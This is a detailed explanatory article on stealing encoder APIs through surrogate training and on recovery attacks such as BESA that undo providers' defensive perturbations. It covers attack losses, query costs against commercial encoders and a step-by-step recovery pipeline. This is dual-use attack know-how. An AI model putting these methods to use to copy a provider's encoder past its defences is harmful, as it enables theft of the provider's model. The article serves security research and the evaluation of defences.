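# Perturbation recovery attacks on encoder APIs: undoing defensive noise in returned feature vectors

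## What is an encoder API, and how is its encoder copied?

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other programs can use for many different tasks. This list is the input's feature vector, also called an "embedding" or "representation" in the research literature. The individual numbers mean little, but the distance between vectors matters. According to *Vector embeddings*, OpenAI's guide to its text encoders, a small distance between two vectors suggests that the two texts are closely related. Similarly, a good image encoder produces vectors for two photographs of stop signs that are closer to each other than to the vector for a photograph of a cat.

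Companies sell access to their encoders through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends an input to the company's servers and gets a feature vector back, but the encoder itself never leaves the servers. One current example is Google's Gemini Embedding 2. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) described it as generally available in April 2026. The encoder accepts text, images, video, audio and documents, and returns 3,072 numbers per input by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* page.

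Suppose a customer wants software that recognises traffic signs. The customer sends labelled photographs of signs to the API, stores the returned vectors, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. To classify a new photograph, the customer sends it to the API and feeds the returned vector to the classifier. Sign recognition is the downstream task in this example. The classifier can be small because the encoder has already extracted most of the features it needs. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier with only two hidden layers to sort signs into 43 classes.

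### How contrastive pre-training makes an encoder

Many image encoders come from contrastive learning, a training method that needs no labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known version called SimCLR. The training program makes two altered copies of each image in a batch by random cropping, flipping or colour changes. It then adjusts the network's weights so that copies of the same image (a positive pair) get similar vectors and copies of different images (a negative pair) get dissimilar ones. The network can only do this well if its output depends on what survives the alterations, such as the shape of a sign, and not on exact brightness.

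A simple linear classifier using the resulting vectors reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. This matched the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, trained on labels from the start.

An attacker would steal an encoder because pre-training one is expensive. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on 400 million pairs of images and texts, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours.

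### Training a surrogate encoder

The attacker is an ordinary paying customer who can send inputs to the provider's encoder (the target encoder) and read the returned vectors, but does not know the encoder's architecture, weights or pre-training data. The attacker also has some unlabelled images, which may come from a quite different source than the provider's. To copy the encoder, the attacker sends these images to the API, stores the returned vectors, and trains a new network (the surrogate encoder) to produce the same vectors for the same images.

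Researchers had been copying classifiers in this way for years, but encoders return more information per query. A classifier returns a label or a handful of confidence scores, while a common image encoder returns 2,048 numbers. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this makes encoders easier to copy. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. In one test, a copy trained on a classifier's confidence scores reached 35.9% accuracy, and a copy trained on the underlying encoder's feature vectors reached 50.0%.

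Research in this area often measures target accuracy and surrogate accuracy. Target accuracy is the share of test images that a downstream classifier labels correctly using vectors from the target encoder's API. Surrogate accuracy is the share it labels correctly using the surrogate encoder's vectors.

Now for the training itself. Write $f_t$ for the target encoder, $f_s$ for the surrogate encoder and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the attacker's images. The plainest attack adjusts the surrogate's weights to make the following average, the matching loss, as small as possible:

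$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f_t(x_i),\, f_s(x_i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance between two vectors, such as straight-line distance. The attacker pays for each $f_t(x_i)$ once, stores it, and reuses it in every round of training.

Plain matching works badly with few images. Liu and colleagues attacked an encoder they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used traffic signs as the downstream task. Target accuracy was 80.67%, but plain matching on 2,500 images gave a surrogate accuracy of 51.50%. An attacker who ignored the API and ran SimCLR on the same images would have done better, reaching 71.40%.

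Their own attack, StolenEncoder, repairs this with altered copies of the attacker's images. The obvious method would be to query the API for each altered copy as well, but with fresh alterations in each of 100 training rounds that comes to 252,500 queries. StolenEncoder avoids the bill by exploiting how the target was made. Contrastive pre-training pushes an image and its altered copy towards the same vector, so the stored vector of the original can stand in for the vector of the copy. With $A(x_i)$ for a randomly altered version of $x_i$, the extra term is

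$$L_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f_t(x_i),\, f_s(A(x_i))\big)$$

and the attacker minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where the weight $\lambda$ is 20 by default. Surrogate accuracy rose to 79.17% with the original 2,500 queries. The version with 252,500 queries reached 79.11%, so the shortcut cost nothing in this test.

Surrogate accuracy measures how useful the copy is, which is not quite the same as how faithful it is. The surrogate reached 79% accuracy and the target 81%, but it is fairer to compare the surrogate with the 71% that the attacker could have reached without the stolen vectors. By that measure, the vectors added about eight points. A surrogate can also score higher than its target. On photographs of house numbers, the surrogate of the same encoder reached 77.04%, while the target reached 59.63%. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the attacker's images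 were closer to house numbers than the provider's were.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) also question the shortcut in $L_2$ in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*. They cut images into many altered patches and found that some patches of one image got vectors closer to those of another image. When they reran StolenEncoder with 2,500 images against their own CIFAR-10 encoder, the surrogate kept only 63.70% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 98% in the original experiments. They used a smaller surrogate network and a simpler downstream classifier, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Still, the attack looks more sensitive to its setting than the original results indicated.

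Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, takes a different approach and brings the contrastive idea into the theft itself. Plain matching treats each image on its own. Cont-Steal also uses the other images in the batch: it pulls the surrogate's vector for an image towards the target's vector for the same image, and pushes it away from the vectors of all the other images, whichever of the two encoders produced them. For each image $i$ in a batch of $N$, the attacker makes two altered copies, sends one to the target encoder to get the vector $T_i$, and feeds the other to the surrogate to get $S_i$. The loss for that image is

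$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(S_i, T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\,s(S_i, T_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,s(S_i, S_k)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite ways). The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed positive number; the smaller it is, the more the loss depends on the other images whose vectors lie closest. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when $S_i$ is far more similar to $T_i$ than to anything else in the batch.

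Cont-Steal alters its images afresh in every round, so 2,500 images and 100 rounds require 250,000 calls to the API. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, these extra queries helped greatly on traffic signs, where the surrogate kept 95.55% of target accuracy against StolenEncoder's 63.70%, but not on handwritten digits (98.03% against 98.76%). Their own method uses fewer queries than Cont-Steal but more than StolenEncoder. It queries ten altered patches of each image, averages the ten vectors, and trains on the average with no further queries.

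There is also no agreement on which distance works best. Straight-line distance beat cosine distance by about 15 points in one of Liu and colleagues' tests. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, the cosine loss beat mean squared error, which is based on straight-line distance, by more than 11 points. An attacker can try several losses on the same stored vectors without making more queries, at least when the attack does not need fresh queries each round.

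### What a copy costs

In 2022, Liu and colleagues used StolenEncoder to copy a commercial encoder, Clarifai's General Embedding. They sent it 5,000 images at $3.20 per thousand, for a total of $16. On traffic signs, accuracy was 61.00% with the target encoder and 58.16% with the surrogate. On the three other downstream tasks, the surrogate kept at least 98% of the target's accuracy. Using the paid API for all four tasks had cost $931.60, at one query for each of the roughly 291,000 images in their datasets. The $16 doesn't include the computation for training the surrogate, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

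Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, later copied larger commercial encoders, the flagship text encoders of OpenAI and Cohere. Each copy cost more than those in earlier work, but still under $300. They estimated the queries at $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere, and most of the rest went on renting a graphics processor. Because these encoders are used in search engines, they scored each one from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked relevant documents. The copies were usable but noticeably worse across a broad set of search tasks unlike the training text. Cohere's encoder scored 52.8 and its copy 47.1, while OpenAI's scored 52.5 and its copy 46.7. On text like that used for training, the copy of Cohere's encoder slightly outscored the original. Tamber and colleagues also found that a plain cosine loss worked better on text than Cont-Steal's loss, though they tested only two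 temperatures.

The basic method has also spread beyond images and text. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) trains surrogates on the vectors returned by encoders of graphs (networks of linked items). *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), which studies how an outsider can work out which text encoder a search system uses, cites earlier experiments as showing that text encoders are easy to steal through an API. However, the dollar figures above come from encoders older than Gemini Embedding 2, so they should not be taken as estimates of what copying it would cost.

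### How providers perturb feature vectors

A provider who cannot tell thieves from customers can alter every vector before returning it. The change is called a perturbation, and the original vector is called the clean vector. The provider hopes that a surrogate trained on altered vectors will be a poor copy, but paying customers have to work with the same altered vectors.

Three of the basic perturbations are easy to show on an invented feature vector with six numbers:

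| Version | Vector |
|---|---|
| Clean | (0.82, −0.47, 0.13, 0.04, −0.91, 0.26) |
| Top-k, with k = 3 | (0.82, −0.47, 0, 0, −0.91, 0) |
| Rounding to one decimal | (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.0, −0.9, 0.3) |
| Gaussian noise, one random draw | (1.13, −0.59, −0.45, 0.48, −0.82, −0.01) |

Liu and colleagues define top-k as keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. Sha and colleagues say only that it keeps the k largest numbers, which, read literally, would mean keeping 0.82, 0.26 and 0.13 here and deleting the −0.91. The two definitions give the same result when a vector has no negative entries.

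Rounding cuts each entry to a fixed number of decimals. Like top-k it is deterministic: the same clean vector always gives the same answer.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each entry, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance sets the strength of the noise. The draw in the table is invented but typical of a variance of 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.45), and it changes the sign of two of the six entries. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variance of 0.2 by default and calls this perturbation "noise poisoning". Because of that name, it can be confused with a fourth perturbation, which is not random.

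That fourth kind is crafted poisoning, or "feature poisoning" in Liu and colleagues' terms. The provider computes, for each query, the change that should do the most damage to a thief's training. It cannot see the thief's surrogate, so it trains a stand-in, $f_s'$, by running StolenEncoder against its own encoder. It then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the thief's loss as large as possible:

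$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f_s'(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f_s'(A(x))\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change and therefore the harm to customers. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the provider the generous advantage of knowing the thief's training settings exactly. The six-number example can't illustrate this perturbation, because $\delta$ depends on the stand-in encoder and the input as well as the clean vector.

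All four defences rely on the attacker training on the returned vectors without modifying them. Ren and colleagues' attacker instead first trains a separate network to turn perturbed vectors back into clean ones, using encoders whose clean and perturbed outputs are both known. The attacker then passes the target's returned vectors through this network and trains the surrogate encoder on the result.

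## What do perturbed feature vectors cost the thief and the paying customer?

Perturbing every vector harms both thieves and customers. A recovery attack is worth building only if the perturbation would otherwise spoil the surrogate, and a provider will keep perturbing only if customers can tolerate the result. Researchers measured both effects mainly in 2022 and 2023, and at least one newer study tests noise. In all the experiments below, the attacker trains on the vectors as returned.

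Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed tests. They pre-trained three target encoders on three photograph collections (CIFAR-10, STL10 and Food101) and attacked each with StolenEncoder. Each encoder returned 512 numbers per image, and the downstream task was classifying traffic signs. They both trained and tested the customer's classifier on perturbed vectors, so it could adapt to the perturbation. The thief has an advantage over the customer because the finished surrogate runs on the thief's own computer, where nobody perturbs its output.

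### Top-k and rounding

For the STL10 encoder, top-k had these effects:

| Entries kept | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| 100 | 72.85% | 74.87% |
| 50 | 67.93% | 72.68% |
| 30 | 60.99% | 69.77% |
| 10 | 48.67% | 63.44% |
| 5 | 41.06% | 47.76% |
| 1 | 18.59% | 17.58% |

When top-k leaves ten entries in the feature vector, the customer loses 26 percentage points of accuracy and the thief loses 11. The thief loses as much as the customer only when a single entry remains. Top-k was a better defense on the Food101 encoder with five entries, where surrogate accuracy (28.16%) fell below target accuracy (36.36%). However, few customers would pay for an encoder that gives them 36% accuracy.

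Rounding was worse for the provider. When features were rounded to one decimal, target accuracy for the STL10 encoder fell from 74.97% to 66.25%, while surrogate accuracy rose slightly, from 74.57% to 75.10%. Across the three encoders, customers lost 8 to 10 points and the thief at most 2.4. At two decimals, target accuracy moved by less than half a point, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that neither accuracy is sensitive to rounding, but the customers' losses at one decimal contradict it.

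Wu and colleagues later tested top-k and rounding against their own, stronger attack on a CIFAR-10 encoder. Top-k again hurt both the thief and the customer, but rounding barely affected either. The harm from rounding presumably depends on how large the entries are, since a vector full of values like 0.03 loses most of its content when rounded to one decimal place.

### Random noise

Sha and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vectors returned by a CIFAR-10 encoder and measured accuracy at sorting STL10 photographs into ten classes. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 10, accuracy with the provider's noisy vectors fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy with the copy stolen by their attack, Cont-Steal, fell from 72.9% to 41.0%, so the noise harmed paying customers more than the thief.

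A short calculation helps to explain why noise can be kinder to the thief. Suppose the attacker trains with squared distance, and the provider adds a random vector $z$ that averages zero. The expected loss on an image $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_s(x) - (f_t(x) + z)\rVert^2 = \lVert f_s(x) - f_t(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on the surrogate's weights, so noise doesn't change which surrogate is best on average, though it makes that surrogate harder to find from a limited number of images. A customer, by contrast, has to classify each new photograph from one noisy vector. Cont-Steal uses a different loss, so the equation does not apply to it exactly. But it queries the API again in every training round, so it gets many independent draws of noise for each image.

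Rounding errors probably cancel in a similar way, since rounding raises some entries and lowers others. Top-k always moves entries towards zero, which may be why it damages the surrogate more.

Other experiments found that noise harmed the thief and the customer more evenly. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, proposes a defence that treats users differently, but it also tests equal noise for everyone, using an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and a thief who sent 50,000 images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than one point for either side. At a standard deviation of 10, the customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.41% to 65.11%, and the thief's from 65.2% to 36.32%. The balance changed with the task. On pictures of clothing the customer lost 25 points and the thief 14, while on STL10 the customer lost 19 and the thief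 32.

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 thus left one provider's customers with chance-level accuracy and another's with 65%. The amount of noise means little without the size of the clean entries, so it is hard to say how severe the default noise in BESA, with its variance of 0.2, would be for a customer. Dubiński and colleagues also write elsewhere in their paper that accuracy falls to chance at a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which does not fit their own result at 10.

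The newest measurement comes from graph encoders. In *ADAGE*, Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) sorted research papers into three classes, using a network that links papers by the same author. With weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.05), the customer and the thief each lost about one percentage point of accuracy. With strong noise (5), the customer's accuracy fell from 89.92% to 37.01% and the thief's from 88.53% to 36.28%, both close to guessing. Xu and colleagues describe this as a test on feature vectors, but the thief's starting accuracy matches their experiment on class probabilities, not the one on feature vectors (87.26%), so the result is weaker evidence about encoders than it appears.

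Noise with a nonzero mean can hurt the thief more than the customer. Dziedzic and colleagues compared noise centred on 0 with noise centred on 10, using 9,000 queries and CIFAR-10 as the downstream task. With noise centred on 0, target accuracy (the customer's) and surrogate accuracy (the thief's) stayed within a point of each other at every strength. With noise centred on 10 and a standard deviation of 2, surrogate accuracy dropped from 66.3% to 56.8% while target accuracy stayed at about 67%. At a standard deviation of 4, target accuracy fell by 5 points and surrogate accuracy by 10.5.

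The customer's classifier can cancel a constant shift by adjusting its own constants, but the surrogate has to learn to reproduce it. Dziedzic and colleagues stress that their attacker did not try to adapt. An attacker who noticed the shift could carry out the simplest form of perturbation recovery by subtracting the average of the returned vectors before training.

### Crafted poisoning

In crafted poisoning, the provider picks the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss of its stand-in surrogate, $f_s'$. If the loss is straight-line distance and only the unaltered image counts, the answer has a simple form:

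$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{f_t(x) - f_s'(x)}{\lVert f_t(x) - f_s'(x)\rVert}$$

The provider pushes the returned vector directly away from the stand-in's vector for the same image, as far as the limit $\epsilon$ allows. The full version also pushes it away from the stand-in's vector for a randomly altered copy of the image, which gets 20 times the weight of the first.

Liu and colleagues gave the provider the thief's exact training settings, which a real provider would have to guess. They also let it train its stand-in for the thief's surrogate on its whole pre-training collection, which had twenty times as many images as the thief had. The stand-in still differed from the actual surrogate because the two were trained on different images.

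The results for the CIFAR-10 encoder, with a limit on the total length of the change, were:

| Limit $\epsilon$ | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| 1 | 80.73% | 74.14% |
| 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% |
| 5 | 80.44% | 72.85% |
| 7 | 75.81% | 68.38% |
| 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% |

In the row for a limit of 3, crafted poisoning weakened the surrogate without any loss to customers. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it weakens the surrogate only by weakening the target. The thief ended up with 71.12%, about the same as the 71.40% from running SimCLR on the same 2,500 images without the API, so by this comparison the stolen vectors gave the thief no benefit.

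The success did not carry over to the STL10 encoder, where the same limit left target and surrogate accuracy almost equal, at 73.59% and 73.70%. It also required the provider to know the thief's settings and solve an optimisation problem for every query. Still, it is the best result for a provider in any of these experiments. Ren and colleagues did not include this perturbation when they tested BESA against top-k, rounding and Gaussian noise.

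Nothing in the optimisation protects customers except the limit on the size of the change. Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what a more careful version would need, starting from a defence for classifiers called prediction poisoning. Suppose the thief trains with mean squared error. On a clean vector and on a perturbed one, the stand-in's weights would move in the directions

$$a = -\tfrac{2}{n} J^{\top}\big(f_s'(x) - f_t(x)\big), \qquad b = -\tfrac{2}{n} J^{\top}\big(f_s'(x) - f_t(x) - \delta\big)$$

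where $n$ is the number of entries and the matrix $J$ records how each entry of the stand-in's output responds to each of its weights. The provider wants $a$ and $b$ to differ as much as possible.

For the customer it wants the opposite. Let $g_y(v)$ be the probability that the customer's classifier, with weights $\phi$, gives to the correct label $y$ when it receives the vector $v$. Training moves its weights in the directions

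$$c = \nabla_\phi \log g_y\big(f_t(x)\big), \qquad d = \nabla_\phi \log g_y\big(f_t(x) + \delta\big)$$

and the provider wants $c$ and $d$ to be as similar as possible. To compute them, it needs a stand-in for the customer's classifier and the correct label for every image. An encoder API receives neither. One customer may be sorting traffic signs and another clothes, and a change that is harmless for the first may ruin the second. Dziedzic and colleagues set out this double problem to show how hard it is, and did not build a defence that solves it.

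### Where the fall from 78.12% to 42.07% comes from

Ren and colleagues introduce BESA by saying that perturbation can cut surrogate accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%, a figure they attribute to StolenEncoder. They add that real providers have adopted such defences, but they don't name any.

The figure comes from Liu and colleagues' test of crafted poisoning on the Food101 encoder, at the largest limit they tried. The thief lost 36 points in that test, but the customer also lost 30, as target accuracy fell from 79.69% to 49.49%. At that accuracy, the customer would do better to run SimCLR themselves than to keep subscribing.

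The losses in this row are so large partly because the limit applies to each entry separately, and how the provider spreads the change across entries can matter more than its total length. The provider may change each of the 512 entries by up to 0.1, so the whole change has a length of at most about 2.3. When Liu and colleagues limited the total length to 3 instead, the same customer lost less than 6 points and the thief lost about 5.

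The 42.07% figure therefore shows that perturbation can badly damage a surrogate, but it is poor evidence that a provider would use that perturbation. It also concerns a defence that BESA's experiments do not cover.

### When a provider might perturb anyway

Top-k, rounding and zero-centred noise are poor defences for a provider who treats all users alike. They did little to the thief at settings customers would hardly notice, and stopped the thief only at settings that ruined the service. Crafted poisoning did better on one of three encoders, under generous assumptions. Recent work has not solved the problem. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* still suggests shortening vectors or adding noise, but warns of lost accuracy. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which deals with language models, describes defences that alter outputs as difficult to deploy where quality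 matters.

If a perturbation is mild enough for customers to tolerate, an ordinary attack often works without any recovery, so a recovery attack may add little. Ren and colleagues assume that the provider keeps perturbed vectors accurate enough for customers, but they report only surrogate accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether customers would have tolerated the perturbations that BESA reverses.

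Recovery matters most when the provider values secrecy enough to accept a worse product, or when it perturbs heavily only for users it suspects of theft, as Dubiński and colleagues and Xu and colleagues propose. In the second case, ordinary customers receive nearly clean vectors, so the provider can add as much noise as it likes to the vectors it sends suspected thieves.

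## How does a recovery attack work, step by step?

The attacker trains a recovery network on pairs of clean and perturbed vectors. The API returns only perturbed vectors, so the attacker has to produce the pairs using other models. Researchers developed the method on classifiers and extended it to encoders in 2025.

### From classifiers to encoders

In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence called Reverse Sigmoid and then tried to break it. Reverse Sigmoid distorts the class probabilities that a classifier returns but usually leaves the most likely class unchanged. Over part of its range, it maps two different clean probabilities to the same perturbed one, so it has no exact inverse.

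Lee and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers to approximate the inverse of the perturbation, using 16,670 pairs of clean and perturbed outputs from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The network recovered some of the lost information, but a copy trained on the recovered probabilities agreed with the original's top label on only 22% of test images. In the paper's main test, a copy trained directly on the perturbed probabilities had reached 40%, and one trained on the top labels alone had reached 78%. The attack failed even though it used clean outputs from the protected classifier, which no outsider could get.

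*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into an attack that an outsider can carry out. The attacker trains several small classifiers on public data and applies a simulated defence to their outputs, which yields as many pairs as needed. D-DAE adds a defence detector, so the attacker doesn't have to know which defence the provider uses. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes this detector as D-DAE's main addition to the earlier work.

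*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), the D-DAE team's journal version, keeps the two parts and reports tests on five datasets and four defences. It reports that recovery improved the accuracy of stolen classifiers by up to 82.42%. If that means percentage points, the copy's accuracy without recovery must have been below 18%, so the defence had almost destroyed the copy in that case. The paper also reports promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

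Independent tests found smaller and less consistent gains. Tang and colleagues rebuilt D-DAE without its detector because they assumed the attacker knew the defence. They used 20 small classifiers, a million training pairs and a three-layer recovery network. The target classifier sorted photographs into 256 categories, and a copy made with no defence in place reached 83.00% accuracy. One defence, which alters the probabilities to misdirect the attacker's training, cut this to 66.20%, and D-DAE raised it to 80.16%. Against rounding to one decimal, however, D-DAE lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.53% to 75.20%. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) still count D-DAE among the greatest threats to their own defence for classifiers.

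In BESA, Ren and colleagues then adapted the method to feature vectors. They argue that D-DAE's networks suit the short, simply distributed outputs of classifiers but would be ineffective on long feature vectors. This is plausible, but they don't report trying those networks on feature vectors, so we can't tell from their results how much the new design contributes.

### Preparing the attack

The attacker prepares on their own computers, without querying the API. They first use contrastive learning to train a pool of shadow encoders on public image collections. Ren and colleagues train 128 by default, varying the architecture and contrastive algorithm because the attacker doesn't know how the provider built the target encoder. A detector or recovery network that works on many different encoders is more likely to work on the target too. If public images are scarce, the attacker can add altered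 copies of them.

The attacker then lists the defences that the provider might use, $f^1, \dots, f^K$, and writes a program for each. The main experiments used top-k, rounding and Gaussian noise. For any shadow encoder $E_m$ and any public image $x$, the attacker can compute the clean vector $E_m(x)$ and its perturbed version under defence $k$, written $E_m^k(x)$. Passing 10,000 images through 128 encoders gives 1.28 million such pairs per defence.

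Each pair helps to train two networks. One is the defence detector $B_k$. It receives an image together with a vector, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that defence $k$ produced the vector. Perturbed vectors carry the label 1 and clean ones the label 0. The other is the recovery network $G_k$, which receives only the perturbed vector and has to output the clean one. Training adjusts its weights $\theta_k$ to solve

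$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G_k(E_m^k(x)),\, E_m(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the clean vector, and the average runs over all shadow encoders and their images. There is one detector and one recovery network for each defence on the list.

Suppose a shadow encoder turns a public photograph into the six-number vector used earlier, (0.82, −0.47, 0.13, 0.04, −0.91, 0.26). The simulated top-k defence, with k = 3, changes this to (0.82, −0.47, 0, 0, −0.91, 0). The top-k detector gets the photograph twice, once with each vector, and learns to tell the two cases apart. The recovery network gets the second vector and, partway through training, might output (0.80, −0.46, 0.08, 0.07, −0.90, 0.12) (invented numbers). The training program compares this output with the clean vector, adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference,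 and moves on to the next pair.

In this example, the network slightly changed the three entries that top-k had left intact. The attacker knows those entries were correct and could copy them back, but BESA's procedure has no such step and passes on the network's output unchanged.

Training on a mixed pool of encoders also limits what a recovery network can learn. Separately trained encoders arrange their features differently, so the third entry may mean one thing in one encoder's vector and something else in another's. Within a single encoder, a large first entry might regularly go with a large third entry, and a recovery network could use this pattern to fill in a missing value. But the pattern is of little use if it differs between shadow encoders and the target follows yet another. Regularities that all the encoders share, such as the typical size of the entries or how often they are close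 to zero, carry over most easily. Ren and colleagues present the variety of shadow encoders purely as an aid to generalisation and don't discuss this drawback.

### From a returned vector to the surrogate encoder

Once the networks are ready, the attacker queries the target encoder as in an ordinary stealing attack. BESA adds its steps between the API's answer and the training of the surrogate:

1. The attacker sends an image $x$ to the API and gets back a vector $v$.
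2. Every detector receives the pair $(x, v)$ and outputs a confidence score.
3. If no score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the attacker treats $v$ as clean and uses it unchanged.
4. Otherwise the attacker picks the defence with the highest score, $k^*$, and replaces $v$ with $G_{k^*}(v)$.
5. The attacker trains the surrogate encoder on $x$ and the resulting vector.

Say that the attacker sends a photograph of a stop sign and gets back a vector with many zeros. The top-k detector might give it a score of 0.97, the rounding detector 0.61 and the noise detector 0.08. Two of these invented scores pass the threshold, but the top-k score is higher, so the attacker runs the top-k recovery network. If $v_i$ is the vector returned for image $x_i$, and the detectors choose the same defence every time, the matching loss from plain encoder stealing becomes

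$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(G_{k^*}(v_i),\, f_s(x_i)\big)$$

The only change is that the recovered vector replaces the returned one. BESA can therefore be added to an existing attack without redesigning it, and Ren and colleagues combine it with plain matching, StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal. The surrogate in their experiments is a ResNet-50 that they had already pre-trained with SimCLR, so some of its accuracy comes from that pre-training and not from the target encoder.

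The attacker can run the detectors once, at intervals, or on every returned vector. Checking once is enough if the provider never changes its defence, but checking every vector is safer if the provider switches between defences or perturbs only some of the vectors. Checking every vector adds little overhead because the detectors run on the attacker's own machine.

BESA's method of choosing between defences has two weaknesses. First, each detector learns to separate one defence from clean vectors, without training on examples of the other defences. The rounding detector might well give a top-k vector a high score, since a zero looks like a rounded number. Comparing scores from separately trained detectors is therefore a rough way to identify the defence, and a single classifier trained on clean vectors and all the defences would be a more natural choice. Second, BESA applies only one recovery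 network to each vector. If the provider both rounds a vector and adds noise, the attacker would need a network trained on that combination to undo both changes.

### What is inside the recovery network?

The recovery network consists of several blocks, each with the same three layers. The first is batch normalisation, which puts the entries on a common scale. For each entry $u$, it subtracts the average $\mu$ of that entry over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

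$$\hat{u} = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}$$

It then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The second layer, LeakyReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, typically 0.01. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could only compute a linear function. The third layer is fully connected, meaning every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the network can estimate a missing entry from the remaining ones.

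This design has two practical constraints. A fully connected layer accepts vectors of only one length, so the shadow encoders must produce vectors as long as the target's, which the attacker can measure from the API's first response. Batch normalisation normally uses stored averages after training, and these come from the shadow encoders' vectors. If the target's entries are much larger or smaller than the shadow encoders', the network will receive numbers unlike those it trained on. An attacker with a few thousand returned vectors could reduce this problem by recomputing the averages from them.

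Ren and colleagues say that MagNet inspired their design. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong classification. Its detectors first reject images that look too unlike normal ones. A reformer network then moves each remaining image towards a similar normal image before it reaches the classifier. BESA also has a detector followed by a repair network, but it repairs what the detector flags instead of rejecting it.

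The networks have less in common. MagNet's use convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. The entries of a feature vector have no such neighbourhoods, so fully connected layers are a sensible replacement. The training differs more. Meng and Chen trained on clean images only, objecting that detectors trained on examples of particular attacks were unlikely to work on attacks made in a different way. BESA trains its detectors and recovery networks on examples of particular defences, so the same objection applies when the provider uses a defence the attacker didn't train on.

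### Is it a generative model?

Ren and colleagues call the recovery network a generative model, or generator, but this is a loose use of the term. A generative model normally learns a probability distribution and can draw samples from it. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) describes such a model for repairing damaged data, which learns the probability of each clean version given the damaged one. By sampling from this model, a program could produce many different clean vectors for the same returned vector.

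BESA's network produces a single estimate of the clean vector. It draws no random numbers, so once trained, it always gives the same output for the same input. The network is a regression from perturbed vectors to clean ones, and when several clean vectors could explain the returned one, its output is a compromise between them. For Gaussian noise and squared error, *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) proves that the best possible output is the posterior mean, a weighted average of nearby clean points. This average may be a vector that the encoder would never produce for any image.

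Ren and colleagues didn't use autoencoders or generative adversarial networks (GANs), two well-known families of generative models, because a recovered vector has as many entries as the perturbed one. They argue that autoencoders compress data into fewer numbers, while GANs turn a short list of random numbers into a larger sample.

This argument about size doesn't work for autoencoders, because an autoencoder's output is the same size as its input. The layers in between may be smaller, but they don't have to be. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) notes that training with noise makes the model learn useful structure even when it has a large number of hidden units. The variational autoencoders that Ren and colleagues cite do add a sampling step that recovery doesn't need, but that is a separate objection.

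BESA's recovery network is close to a denoising autoencoder. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes a denoising autoencoder as one that learns to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted version. BESA's network does this, with the simulated defence as the corruption. MagNet's reformer, which BESA's design is modelled on, is also an autoencoder.

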